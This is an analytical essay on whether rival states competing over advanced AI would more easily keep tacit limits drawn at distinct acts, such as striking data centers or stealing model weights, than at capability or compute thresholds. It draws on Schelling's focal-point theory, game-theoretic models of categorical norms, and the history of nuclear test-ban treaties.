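# Would AI Rivals Draw Their Lines at Hostile Acts or at Capability Levels?

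## What is the difference between limiting an act and limiting a capability?

States competing over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may come to respect limits that no treaty sets. On one view, these limits form more easily around distinct acts, such as attacking a data center, stealing a trained AI model, or putting an AI system in control of nuclear weapons, than around how capable an AI system has become. If that is right, two rivals could leave each other's data centers alone for years without agreeing on a limit to AI capability.

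The reasoning comes from the theory of tacit bargaining, which the American economist Thomas Schelling developed during the Cold War to explain how enemies keep a war limited when they cannot or will not negotiate. Schelling was writing about troops, poison gas and nuclear weapons, so applying the theory to AI is an inference, and it needs at least one premise that he did not supply.

### The rivals and what they are building

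The rivals are chiefly the United States and China, the focus of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the race to build AI with general, human-level abilities. Companies do most of the building. Several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out, and foreign governments may fear what the United States would do if it had such systems well before they did. At the extreme, they may fear for their states' survival, which could tempt them to attack early. But a war over AI would be ruinous for both sides, so each has something to gain from limits even while trying to get ahead.

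"Most or all cognitive tasks" is already a matter of degree. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, contrasts AI, which has no endpoint, with the space race, whose end was marked by a flag on the Moon. Each new AI model is better than the last at some tasks and about the same at others, and a given model can do more with better tools or more time to work. These small steps can still come quickly, so a system's successors may go from clumsy to expert within a couple of years without changing category on any particular day.

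### How rivals find a stopping place without talking

Two enemies who would both rather stop short of all-out war have to stop at the same place, and often they cannot discuss where. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, treats this as a problem of matching expectations. Where one side should stop depends on where it expects the other to stop, which depends on where the other expects the first to stop, and so on. Calculation alone cannot settle where to stop, but a focal point can. A focal point is an outcome that people settle on without talking because each expects the other to notice it too. The quality that makes it stand out to both sides is usually called salience, though Schelling mostly wrote "prominence".

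In one of Schelling's puzzles, two players each command an army on a map, and each wants as much territory as possible without a fight. They must each send their troops to a line without communicating. The armies fight if the lines overlap, and the players are told to assume a clash if there is a sizable gap, so they need matching lines to avoid a fight. Of the 22 people who played one side, 14 drew their line exactly along the river on the map, as did 14 people on the other side. The 15 players who drew it elsewhere chose 14 different lines. Of the 56 possible pairings of those 15 players across the two sides, one produced a match.

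Players chose the river because the map had only one. A road might have made as good a border, but the map had several, so a player who chose a road could not expect the other to pick the same one. The river wasn't especially fair to either army, but players who might have liked more ground accepted it because they had no better guess about what the other player would do.

Schelling called the sample unscientific, and the players had little or nothing at stake. Stakes have remained low in later laboratory work. In a 2014 study of focal points in bargaining games, they were a few dollars, according to the American Economic Association. Experiments like these can show that people can coordinate this way, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a government would trust the method in a crisis.

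Schelling concluded from the puzzles, and from some history, that rivals can tacitly agree on a limit only if it differs from its alternatives in kind, not just in degree. A negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent can fall back to 50 and hold firm there, but one who falls back to 49 seems likely to keep conceding, because there is no obvious reason to stop at 49.

Some numbers can still work, such as fifty-fifty, which people find easily. But a number's appeal can be fragile. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two players with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax bill without conferring, and most settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added data on family size and spending habits, most players chose an even split instead.

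European armies did not use poison gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, and Schelling asked what other rule they could have reached without a formal negotiation. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, and some might have been more impartial than a complete ban, but an army that adopted one would have had no way of knowing which one its enemy had in mind. A complete ban avoided the questions of how much gas was allowed, where, and under what circumstances.

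Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966) makes the same argument about nuclear weapons. A rule of "no nuclears" needs no explanation. If a rule allows ten, someone can ask why not eleven, and if it allows one on a single vital bridge, it becomes easier to find a second target almost as compelling. By the time Schelling wrote, engineers could make nuclear weapons small enough that some planners saw them as another form of artillery. Schelling accepted much of this technical point but denied that it settled anything. He argued that the limit had authority because each side believed the other recognized it, and that the growing range of sizes and uses only made it harder to find a natural limit other than zero.

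Schelling's own advice was not always consistent with this. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, recounts that a memo from Schelling reached President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The memo proposed that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use them selectively, to convey resolve and shared risk rather than to win the battle. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that if the Americans used three, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve, until somebody decided that the point was to strike first. His objection is very close to Schelling's own complaint about "some".

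Schelling held that the theory helps show where to look for the terms of a tacit agreement, but not how likely the parties are to reach one. Salience also depends partly on what people say and do. Schelling thought that talks on a nuclear test ban would strengthen the sense that nuclear weapons are different from other weapons, and that using nuclear explosives for digging would weaken it. So the theory leaves open the possibility that governments could make some level of AI capability stand out by talking about it for long enough.

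### Acts, capabilities and amounts of computation

Schelling distinguishes differences in kind from differences in degree. Every rule in the examples about gas and nuclear weapons limits an act, even the rules that would fail, such as one that allows ten nuclear strikes but not eleven. The claim about AI therefore needs a further assumption, that the acts rivals worry about mostly differ in kind from leaving each other alone, while levels of AI capability mostly differ from one another in degree. This is plausible, but each proposed line has to be checked, and some acts will not be clearly different in kind. Bombing a data center is distinct enough, but tampering with its cooling system so that it runs a little slower is much closer to a difference in degree, like using "some gas".

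A state crosses an act-based limit by doing a particular thing, such as destroying a data center. An AI system crosses a capability threshold when it becomes able to do something, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Either can happen without the other. If a government gives the authority to launch nuclear weapons to a crude program that could have run on the computers of the 1980s, it has crossed a line about acts but no threshold of advanced capability. Another government may have crossed a capability threshold without handing over any authority, because it has an AI system good enough to run its nuclear forces but keeps the system well away from them.

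A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model. It stands in for capability because more computation has tended to produce more capable models, and because people can estimate it before they know what the finished model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, and capability as a trigger for deciding whether a developer needs more safety measures before it goes ahead. The paper deals with rules for companies, not rivalry between states.

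Here are six possible lines, sorted by what it takes to cross them. (Model weights, in the second row, are the numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever copies them has the model.)

| Possible line | What crosses it | Kind of line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No missile strikes on a rival's data centers | The strike | Act |
| No theft of a rival's model weights | The copying | Act |
| No AI system with authority to launch nuclear weapons | The handover of authority | Act |
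| No AI system able to carry out AI research without human help | The ability, even if nobody uses it | Capability |
| No AI system able to break into well-defended networks by itself | The ability, even if it attacks nothing | Capability |
| No training run above a set amount of computation | Going ahead with such a run | Compute: an act standing in for a capability |

The last row, a limit on very large training runs, is hard to classify. In form it limits an act, because starting a run is something a developer does. But a rival objects to the run only because of what the model may be able to do afterwards, and a run just under the limit is about as worrying as one just over it. If developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, runs under the limit could also produce the models it was meant to prevent. "No very large training runs" is worded like "no gas" but has most of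 the difficulties of "some gas". A ban on all training would be perfectly clear, but it would also shut down the industry.

### Tacit limits, declared red lines and treaties

Limits differ in how they come to bind rivals as well as in what they forbid. A tacit limit is one that rivals observe without a signed agreement, because each expects the other to observe it. A red line is a limit set by one side, which says or implies that it will respond if the other crosses it. A treaty is a text that both sides have signed. Evidence about one of these is often not evidence about the others.

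The main evidence for a tacit limit is that something did not happen. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) looked back on six decades without nuclear weapons being used in war and wavered between calling this an achievement and calling it good fortune. The same doubt would apply if no government took some feared step with AI for ten years. Rivals might recognize a shared limit, or nobody might have seen much to gain from taking the step. Cases are informative when a state had the means and a real motive to cross the line but held back.

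The effect of a declared red line depends largely on whether the other side believes the threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling writes that nobody doubted Churchill when he said the British would fight on their own beaches, whereas going to war over Poland was a matter of policy. A government has to work to make the second kind of threat persuasive. A rival may also respect a red line only out of fear, without accepting it as a rule for both sides, and may test it once the fear wears off. So a red line that holds for a while is weak evidence of a shared expectation.

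An announcement can help create a focal point. Schelling imagined two people on a plane, one of whom idly remarks that if they ever had to find each other on the ground, the highest hill would be the place to go. The other may think this is a stupid idea, but if they do have to jump, both will head for the hill because it is the only place either has suggested. A joint statement can presumably work at least as well as an idle remark. In 2024, for example, the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

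Proposals for AI use both forms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a regime of sabotage threats might arise without explicit coordination, but formal or informal agreements may also be desirable, including ones that define which AI capabilities are of concern. If the claim about acts and levels is correct, rivals should find that definition the hardest part to settle by watching each other.

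No outside authority forces states to comply with either treaties or tacit limits. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that treaties generally rely on reciprocity instead. The same paper lists clear lines among the conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed, so clarity helps written agreements as well as tacit ones. Negotiators can also add detail. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that, with ample time and legal resources, they could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. A treaty that caps missiles at a certain number therefore shows that states can accept that number once both have signed, but not whether they would have arrived at it without negotiating.

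A failure to negotiate a limit does not show that governments won't observe one. Diplomats may fail to agree because they have too many versions to choose from, while their governments still observe the one crude limit that needs no drafting. The limit on poison gas was partly formal and partly tacit. The European belligerents of the Second World War had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. Schelling thought the Protocol did not by itself explain why they held back. In his view, it gave them a rule they could keep if they chose to, and the penalty for breaking it was that the other side would break it too.

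## Why might rivals settle on an act more easily than on a level?

An unwritten limit is more likely to hold if both rivals have the same line in mind and both can see when either crosses it. It also helps if each knows that the other saw the crossing, and if no nearby line seems just as good, since both rivals could otherwise drift to that one.

Schelling's work on focal points covers the naming of the line and the lack of good alternatives nearby. The point about knowing what the other saw comes more from later game theory. Neither Schelling nor the game theorists discussed here were writing about AI.

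### Testing a strike and an ability

Two possible lines are "no missile strikes on a rival's data centers" and "no AI system able to carry out AI research without human help". Two governments that had never discussed the matter would probably mean the same thing by a missile strike, but they might not mean the same thing by "without human help". A system might need a researcher to choose the topic, check the results once a week, or step in when it gets stuck, and each government would have to guess how much help the other had in mind. The line against strikes has unclear cases too, such as a strike on the power station next door, but a strike on the data center itself would clearly cross it.

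A strike also leaves visible damage, whereas an ability can go unnoticed, even by the company that has it, until someone tests the model. Officials looking at the same evidence may disagree about whether a country has reached a given level. By 2015, according to the defense website War on the Rocks, senior American defense officials had said in public at least four times that North Korea could put a nuclear weapon on a missile able to reach US territory, while the White House played this down. North Korea could hardly have known from these conflicting statements whether it had crossed an American line set at that ability.

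Seeing a rival cross a line may not be enough if the response depends on what others saw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive knowing that their instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud, they all know that they all know, and it becomes common knowledge. A missile strike on a data center would be in the news within hours. But an estimate of a rival's unreleased model may rest on secret sources, and the government that holds it may not want to reveal how much it knows.

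In *Common Knowledge and State-Dependent Equilibria*, Dalkiran, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) worked out how much of this shared knowledge people need in games where each player wants to do what the other does. The players can act differently after an event only if each is sure enough that it happened, sure enough that the other is sure enough, and so on. How sure they must be depends on what a player stands to lose by moving alone.

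In one example, two religious men spot each other in a bar and look away before their eyes meet. Each would confess to the rabbi if he expected the other to, but without eye contact neither can count on the other confessing, so both keep quiet. A government that discovers a covert intrusion and says nothing may be doing something similar. Its silence avoids a confrontation but also leaves both sides free to carry on as before.

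Rivals may settle more easily on a line at the first strike because there is nowhere else to draw one between no strikes and one strike. A line based on how much help a system needs could always be moved slightly, since the amount of help varies by degree.

Schelling also asked whether the other side could answer a breach in kind. Goldstein uses this point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to argue that a war between AI systems and humans would be hard to limit, because the AI systems might have no cities or civilians for the humans to spare in return. Rival states are much more alike. If both have data centers, each can answer a strike by hitting the other's. But a state that has fallen behind can't respond to a rival crossing a capability level by crossing it too, because it doesn't yet know how.

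### What happens at the cutoff

Even if both sides managed to agree on a level, enforcing it would still be a problem. *Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem with a simple model. Two governments watch a third and would like to punish it for going too far, but neither wants to punish alone. In the paper's example, France and the United States are deciding whether to sanction Syria, either for killing more than 1 percent of its civilians or for using chemical weapons.

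For AI, imagine two allies that want to punish a third country if its AI program passes a certain level. The payoffs to one ally might look like this:

| | The other punishes | The other stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This ally punishes | 4 | 0 |
| This ally stays out | 2 | 3 |

If this ally thinks the other will punish with probability *q*, punishing is worth 4*q* on average, and staying out is worth 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − *q*. So it should punish only if *q* is at least 0.6. In general, if the payoffs are *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the threshold is (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)). It rises with the loss from punishing alone, *d* − *b*, and falls with the gain from joining in, *a* − *c*.

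Now suppose the limit is 50 points on some scale of capability. Each ally estimates the third country's level with an independent error of up to 10 points either way, and neither has any prior reason to think one level more likely than another. If an ally's estimate is exactly 50, the other's is as likely to be below 50 as above it, so the first ally sees a 50 percent chance that the other will punish. That is less than the 60 percent it needs, so it stays out.

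Its estimate would have to be about 52.1, calculated from a formula that Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues derive in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a later version of the same work. But the other ally can work this out too. If both now punish only above 52.1, an ally with an estimate of 52.1 is back at 50 percent and would need 54.2. After ten rounds the cutoff is about 71, and it keeps rising. Better intelligence slows the rise but doesn't stop it. If the errors were at most 1 point, each round would still add about 0.2 of a point.

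If bolder governments needed only 40 percent confidence, an ally with an estimate just under 50 would already want to punish, and the cutoff would fall until both punished at any level. Under these assumptions, the cutoff is stable only if the required confidence is exactly 50 percent.

The result doesn't depend on reasoning through endless rounds, which real governments don't do. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread and a few players tried new ones at random. The average cutoff drifted until everyone always punished or nobody ever did. (One sentence in the 2018 draft reverses the direction of the drift, but the draft's example agrees with the direction given here.) Adding more enforcers gave similar results, and letting the punishments vary in size did not generally keep the cutoff stable either.

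### When a level can hold

In the model so far, the gain from punishing is the same at every level of capability. This is probably wrong for AI, because governments would fear a very capable system more than a mediocre one. Suppose that, as the danger of doing nothing grows, the required confidence falls at a constant rate, from 60 percent at level 50 to 50 percent at level 70 and lower still above that. The cutoff then climbs from 50 and stops at about 70, where each ally's 50 percent confidence in the other is just enough.

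But the allies couldn't move the cutoff by announcing a different one. If they announced a limit of 90, an ally with an estimate of 89 would see about a 45 percent chance that the other would punish. At that estimate, it would need only about a 40 percent chance to want to punish too, so it would want to act below the announced limit. The same reasoning would then apply at lower estimates, step by step, until the cutoff was back at about 70. If an ally lost less by punishing alone, the cutoff would settle lower.

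This version is close to the "global games" that economists have studied since the 1990s, in which players get slightly different information about something that affects their payoffs. Dalkiran and colleagues summarize the main results. Carlsson and van Damme showed that as the errors in the players' information shrink toward zero, only one equilibrium remains, in which players take the action that is less risky given their doubts about each other. Morris and Shin used the same approach to find the point at which a currency collapses or depositors run on a bank.

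Under the formal argument, then, governments may still be able to act on a level of capability, but they can't put the cutoff wherever they like. To stay below the cutoff, the country they are watching would have to know how much the others fear its program and what they think they would lose by responding. It may get this wrong even if everyone is behaving sensibly.

A level can also hold if the evidence comes in a few large steps. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that if estimates are never off by more than one step, a cutoff can hold for any required confidence from 33 to 67 percent. With errors of up to two steps, the range shrinks to between 40 and 60 percent, and by the same arithmetic, errors of up to three steps would rule out the 60 percent used above. Governments can't get the same result just by dividing a smooth scale into tiers, because an official who knows that a program is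 barely inside the top tier still has reason to doubt that the ally put it there.

Rivals can more easily keep to a level if they share a measurement of it. Hoffman and colleagues imagine Harvard students who wear flip-flops only when the big public thermometer reads 95 degrees or more. They can keep to this cutoff because they all read the same thermometer. France and the United States could do the same with casualty figures if they could commit to reviewing all their estimates together. Allies might manage this for AI, but it would take a good deal of organization, and rivals relying on a tacit limit may have no such arrangement.

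### The same game with an act

The third country has either committed the act or it hasn't, though each ally may be mistaken about which. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance beforehand that it has. If it has, each ally has a 95 percent chance of detecting the act. If it hasn't, each ally has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. As before, the errors are independent.

Each ally will then see signs of the act with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.104. Both will see signs with probability 0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 0.0903. An ally that has seen signs can therefore be about 87 percent sure (0.0903 / 0.104) that the other has too, which is well above the 60 percent it needs. An ally that has seen nothing gives the other less than a 2 percent chance of having seen something, so it stays out. So neither ally has a reason to depart from the rule.

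Now suppose the act is easy to hide, and each ally detects it only 30 percent of the time. An ally that sees signs of it would be 77 percent sure that the act had taken place, but only about 23 percent sure that the other ally saw signs too. It would stay out because it couldn't count on the other to join. So the advantage of limiting an act comes largely from the act's visibility. A hidden act can be harder to enforce against than a level that everyone measures with the same instrument.

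False alarms also matter, especially for rare acts. If the act had a 1 percent chance beforehand, an ally using the original detectors would be only 47 percent sure that the other had seen signs. This hardly matters for a bombed building, which inspectors can examine, but it is more of a problem for something like a suspected computer intrusion, where an innocent fault can look like an attack.

Hoffman and colleagues accept that rules about acts appeal to people partly because categories are easier to notice and describe. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, since governments keep such rules even when the stakes are high and officials have had time to think. For AI, the two explanations may well work together, because officials who struggle to say what level they mean will also struggle to guess what an ally has concluded about it.

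### Two rivals instead of two allies

The model fits allies deciding whether to punish a third country. It fits two rivals less well, because one of them is the violator and knows what it did. With the original detectors, a state that had committed the act would expect its rival to notice 95 percent of the time. If the rival saw signs of the act, it would be 91 percent sure the act had happened. Neither state would need to worry about what a second observer had seen.

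A state may also be willing to respond alone. Hoffman and colleagues expect cutoffs to work better in that case, and they point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency can sue a company for exceeding a pollution limit without waiting for others to join. A government that could sabotage a rival's AI project by itself could choose a capability level and act when the rival reached it. The cutoff would then not keep rising indefinitely, though the rival would still have to work out where it was.

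The more serious problem for two rivals is that one of them can go slightly over the limit. In the earlier example, the limit is 50 and estimates can be off by up to 10 points. If a government responds only when its estimate is over 60, because anything lower might be an error, it will respond to a rival whose true level is 55 only a quarter of the time. That rival will probably avoid a response, and if it does, it may try 57 next.

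Ordinary people's reactions to violations seem to depend more on the kind of act than on its size. In an online experiment with 501 people in the United States and Canada, Yoeli and colleagues described a government that either had executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders or faced unproven rumors of executions. Respondents judged an execution far more harshly than a rumor, but ten executions hardly more harshly than one. In another story, one country invaded another's island. Support for defending the island rose slightly with the number of inhabitants, but the invasion itself raised support much more.

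These results are only suggestive. Most respondents had no professional reason to think about such decisions, and each saw only one number for a given story, so they had nothing to compare it with. The range from one to ten is also narrow.

But in another of their experiments, which used small sums of money, 578 people paid either to punish someone for a choice that affected a stranger or to protect themselves from such a choice. The size of the possible loss mattered more to those protecting themselves. A state watching a rival's AI program is mostly trying to protect itself, so it may care a great deal about the rival's capability level, even if levels make poor shared rules.

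### How weak lines give way

The political scientist Dan Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes crises as contests over small gains. One state sets red lines, and the other tries to take as much as it can without clearly crossing them. It often does this by a fait accompli, taking something first and leaving the other side to decide whether it is worth a fight. In Altman's account, lines are most exposed to this when they are imprecise, arbitrary, incomplete or unverifiable. The table gives a possible example of each weakness for AI.

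| Weakness | In a limit on acts | In a limit on capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imprecise | "No interference with data centers", which may or may not cover slowing one down | "No AI research without human help", which leaves open how much help counts |
| Arbitrary | No more than two attacks a year | A score of no more than 80 on some test |
| Incomplete | A ban on striking data centers that leaves out their power lines | A limit on any single model that leaves out many weaker ones working together |
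| Unverifiable | No copying of model weights, if thieves can do it without leaving a trace | No model above a certain level, if companies can keep one secret |

Limits on acts can have all of these weaknesses. But rivals can often avoid arbitrary or imprecise limits by agreeing on a cruder one, such as no attacks at all. The equivalent for capability is a ban on all training, which neither rival would be likely to accept.

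Altman's evidence comes from the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the Cuban missile crisis, and data on land grabs since 1918. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a gray area, either an island between two countries or a stretch of unclear border. States usually know where most of their borders are, so the unclear parts attracted a disproportionate share of the grabs. But a third of the grabs were elsewhere, so a clear line does not always prevent one. Altman and Powers (2022) point out in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line.

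The closest parallel to AI is the attempt to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons. Altman and Miller compare several points on the way to a bomb where governments could draw the line, including enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one, and ask how a determined country could exploit the weaknesses of each. An early line gives more warning, but it may also forbid things that a country wants to do for other reasons. AI has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because the abilities that worry a rival may also be the ones that make a system worth selling.

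Lines drawn at acts can erode gradually too, if the act comes in many versions. Western governments sending weapons to Ukraine, for example, could move to more powerful weapons one type at a time. By September 2024, according to The Nation (2024), Ukraine was using Western equipment ranging from tanks to F-16 fighters and long-range missiles, and was hitting targets inside Russia. After many perceived Russian red lines had been crossed, some commentators and President Zelensky concluded that the West had little to fear from crossing more.

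Alternatively, Russia may have had no fixed lines. Gould-Davies argues that it has only a range of options at any moment, which it weighs by their risks and benefits. This resembles the case in which payoffs, rather than declarations, set the cutoff. If Gould-Davies is right, the West's success with one type of weapon was weak evidence about the next, since Russia would weigh each step afresh.

### Can a round number be a focal point?

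One objection is that people often coordinate on numbers. Goldstein recalls that when Schelling's players had to name the same positive number without talking, they tended to pick 1. Two governments might settle just as easily on a score of 50 percent or a round amount of computation, even if the number doesn't mean anything. In passages of *Arms and Influence* collected in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling observes that lines of latitude are arbitrary but can serve as limits because they are "on everybody's map".

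This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a level can never stand out, but there are usually several round numbers to choose from. In the same passages, Schelling asks whether anyone would expect both sides in a war to keep their ordinary bombs below one ton, ten tons or fifty, all of which are round numbers. Whether a level is a round number also depends on the scale. Half marks on a hard test of AI ability might correspond to 93 percent on an easier one, and there is no standard scale for capability as there is for latitude.

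A round number also doesn't solve the enforcement problem. In the example with the two allies, both knew the limit was 50. They failed to enforce it because each had its own uncertain estimate of where the third country stood, and neither could be confident about the other's estimate. A round number is more promising when both sides can count the same things, such as missiles in silos, and expect to get the same answer.

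## Have earlier rivals drawn lines at acts or at levels?

The United States and the Soviet Union tried both kinds of limit on nuclear testing. In 1963 they banned tests in certain places, and in 1974 they signed a treaty against tests above a certain size. The rivals and the weapons were the same both times, so this comparison is fairer than most.

### Nuclear tests in the open and underground

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union first tried to stop nuclear testing without a treaty. All three stopped in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The rule "no tests" is about as simple as "no gas", but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

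The treaty the three countries signed in August 1963 was narrower. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests. Neither superpower tested in any of the banned places again. A test in the atmosphere spreads fallout that other countries can collect from the air, so neither could have expected to keep one secret.

Even this line was not perfectly clear, because an underground explosion also broke the treaty if it sent radioactive debris across a border. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that this happened several times and that the two governments filed serious claims against each other. The United States was still complaining about such leaks in 1987, according to *Soviet N-test attacked*, a newspaper report from the time held by Papers Past. But a leak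 from underground was plainly different from a test in the open, and neither government used the other's leaks as an excuse to resume open testing.

The 1974 treaty set a ceiling of 150 kilotons on underground weapons tests. By Timerbaev's account, almost everyone involved in choosing the number had started with a different one. The Soviet ministries wanted a sliding scale, with one or two explosions of more than 1,000 kilotons, three or four of 500, and so on down. The Soviet delegates saw that this would need very strict monitoring, which they weren't prepared to accept. Timerbaev expected a single limit of perhaps 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. The two delegations wrote the rest of the treaty in about three weeks and left a blank for the number.

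The American military wanted a limit of 600 kilotons on nuclear tests. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger thought this was too high and agreed on 200 with his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, but then decided that 200 was also a bit high. At the Moscow summit, President Nixon proposed 150. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, discussed it with two colleagues in another room and then accepted, while Gromyko was still holding out for 200. Timerbaev heard most of this from an American official ten years later and considers it fairly reliable. If it is, two governments that both wanted a limit had trouble agreeing on a number even with their diplomats in the same building, and they would probably not have arrived at 150 by watching each other's tests.

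Once they had the number, though, the two countries kept to it for years without a treaty in force. The limit was due to take effect on March 31, 1976, according to the State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts*. Neither country had ratified the treaty by then. That year each separately announced that it would observe the limit anyway, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and the treaty did not come into force until December 1990.

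This case counts against any strong version of the claim that rivals can't keep to a level without a binding treaty, as does the case of the 1979 SALT II treaty, which capped missiles and bombers. The United States never ratified it, but both sides kept to several of its numbers until November 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles. In both cases, however, the rivals were observing numbers their negotiators had already written down.

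Keeping to the 150-kiloton limit also required fairly little sacrifice. By the early 1970s, Timerbaev writes, both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads and had much less need for very big tests. AI developers, by contrast, expect their most valuable systems to be ones they haven't built yet.

### The dispute over yields

Seismologists estimate the size, or yield, of an underground explosion from the waves it sends through the earth. American analysts had calibrated their method for the test site in Nevada, where hot and possibly partly molten rock absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on cold, solid rock that carries the waves well. A Soviet test therefore looked bigger than an American test of the same size.

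Analysts could correct for the geology, but they disagreed about how much, and random error remained. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, notes that officials often described the uncertainty as a factor of two. If analysts measured a test at 150 kilotons, they could be 95 percent sure that the true yield was between 75 and 300. According to the study, newer methods could reduce this to a factor of about 1.5, or a range of 100 to 225.

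With so much uncertainty, accusations were easy to make. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported a congressman's charge that a Soviet test in September 1980 yielded between 320 and 640 kilotons. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely" to have broken the limit (Reagan Library, 1984). It repeated its concerns in a March 1987 report (Reagan Library, 1987).

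The accusations that Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit were probably wrong. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed them on a failure to allow properly for differences between the American and Soviet test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. About as many American tests did when analysts measured them the same way. We would expect this if both countries were complying, since the estimate for a test at exactly 150 kilotons is as likely to fall above the limit as below it.

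For several years the United States publicly accused its rival of breaking a limit that the rival was probably keeping. One reason this didn't do more damage is that the treaty gave the two governments a way to ask each other questions. A document that Timerbaev kept from 1985 lists 13 American inquiries about suspiciously large Soviet tests and eight Soviet inquiries about American ones. The governments made these inquiries quietly, and little came of them. Rivals relying on a purely tacit limit might have no such routine, and without one, a government that suspected a breach would have to either ignore it or respond.

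The Office of Technology Assessment also argued that random error is not much help to a cheat. Suppose estimates have a factor-of-two uncertainty, with errors that are independent from one test to the next, and a country secretly tests at 200 kilotons. Each test then has about a 13 percent chance of measuring above 300, which would be hard to explain away. Over ten tests, the chance that at least one measures that high is about 74 percent. (For a country that tests ten times at exactly 150, it is about 22 percent, so an honest country could also have some explaining to do.)

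This partly answers the worry that a rival could go slightly past a capability limit, but it works best when the rival has to repeat the violation. A country that wanted reliable new warheads would probably need several large tests, but a company needs to train a given AI model only once. Foreign analysts could estimate that model's abilities many times, but if they were all unaware of the same secret technique, they would all make the same mistake.

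The superpowers eventually dealt with the problem by letting each other measure their explosions. In 1988 they ran joint experiments at both test sites. One method, CORRTEX, uses a cable lowered into a hole next to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed of the crushing gives the yield. According to Timerbaev, the explosion in Nevada measured 180 kilotons, above the agreed limit of 150, and the embarrassed Americans asked the Soviets not to mention it publicly. If the Americans could exceed the limit by 30 kilotons while demonstrating how to check it, a country could clearly breach it by accident.

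Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules on June 1, 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the rules gave each side access to the other's test sites, with special measurements for tests planned above 50 kilotons. Negotiators had drafted the treaty in three weeks, but they took 16 years to agree on a way of measuring tests that the US Senate would accept.

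The negotiators had a similar problem with nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals or storing gas. An explosive for digging a canal is not essentially different from a bomb, and inspectors had no practical way to tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. The negotiators decided to classify explosions by location. Any explosion at a test site counted as a weapons test, and peaceful explosions had to take place elsewhere. A government could still have disguised a weapons test as canal digging, but both sides could see which rule applied.

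A ban on all tests wouldn't have removed the measuring problem completely. There is always some size below which seismologists can't be confident of catching a test, especially if the tester muffles the explosion in a large underground cavity. In 1988, experts' estimates of the smallest explosion they could reliably monitor ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. The rule would have been clear, but rivals could still have argued about whether a small tremor was a test.

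### Missiles and weapons in space

On April 18, 2022, the United States said it would stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles that fly directly from the earth to their target. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. Such debris makes the act very hard to hide and threatens every country's satellites, including the testing country's own.

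It is much less clear whether the limit binds rivals. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution that called on others to make the same commitment, but Russia and China voted against it. No country is known to have destroyed a satellite in a missile test between the American announcement and the end of 2024. This is weak evidence of restraint, because only four countries had ever done this, and none did it often.

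Russia and China wanted a broader treaty. Their draft, presented in 2008 and revised in 2014, would ban placing weapons in outer space. That is an act, but others can identify it only if they know whether the object is a weapon. The draft defines a weapon by what it was built or converted to do, and a satellite with a robotic arm could repair another satellite or wreck it. The United States objected that the draft had no verification system and left out ground-based anti-satellite missiles, which both Russia and China had tested.

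The American pledge has the opposite gap, since it rules out a visible event but lets every country keep its missiles, improve them, and test them against empty points in space. In a similar pledge for AI, a government would promise not to use a system for sabotage while continuing to build systems capable of it.

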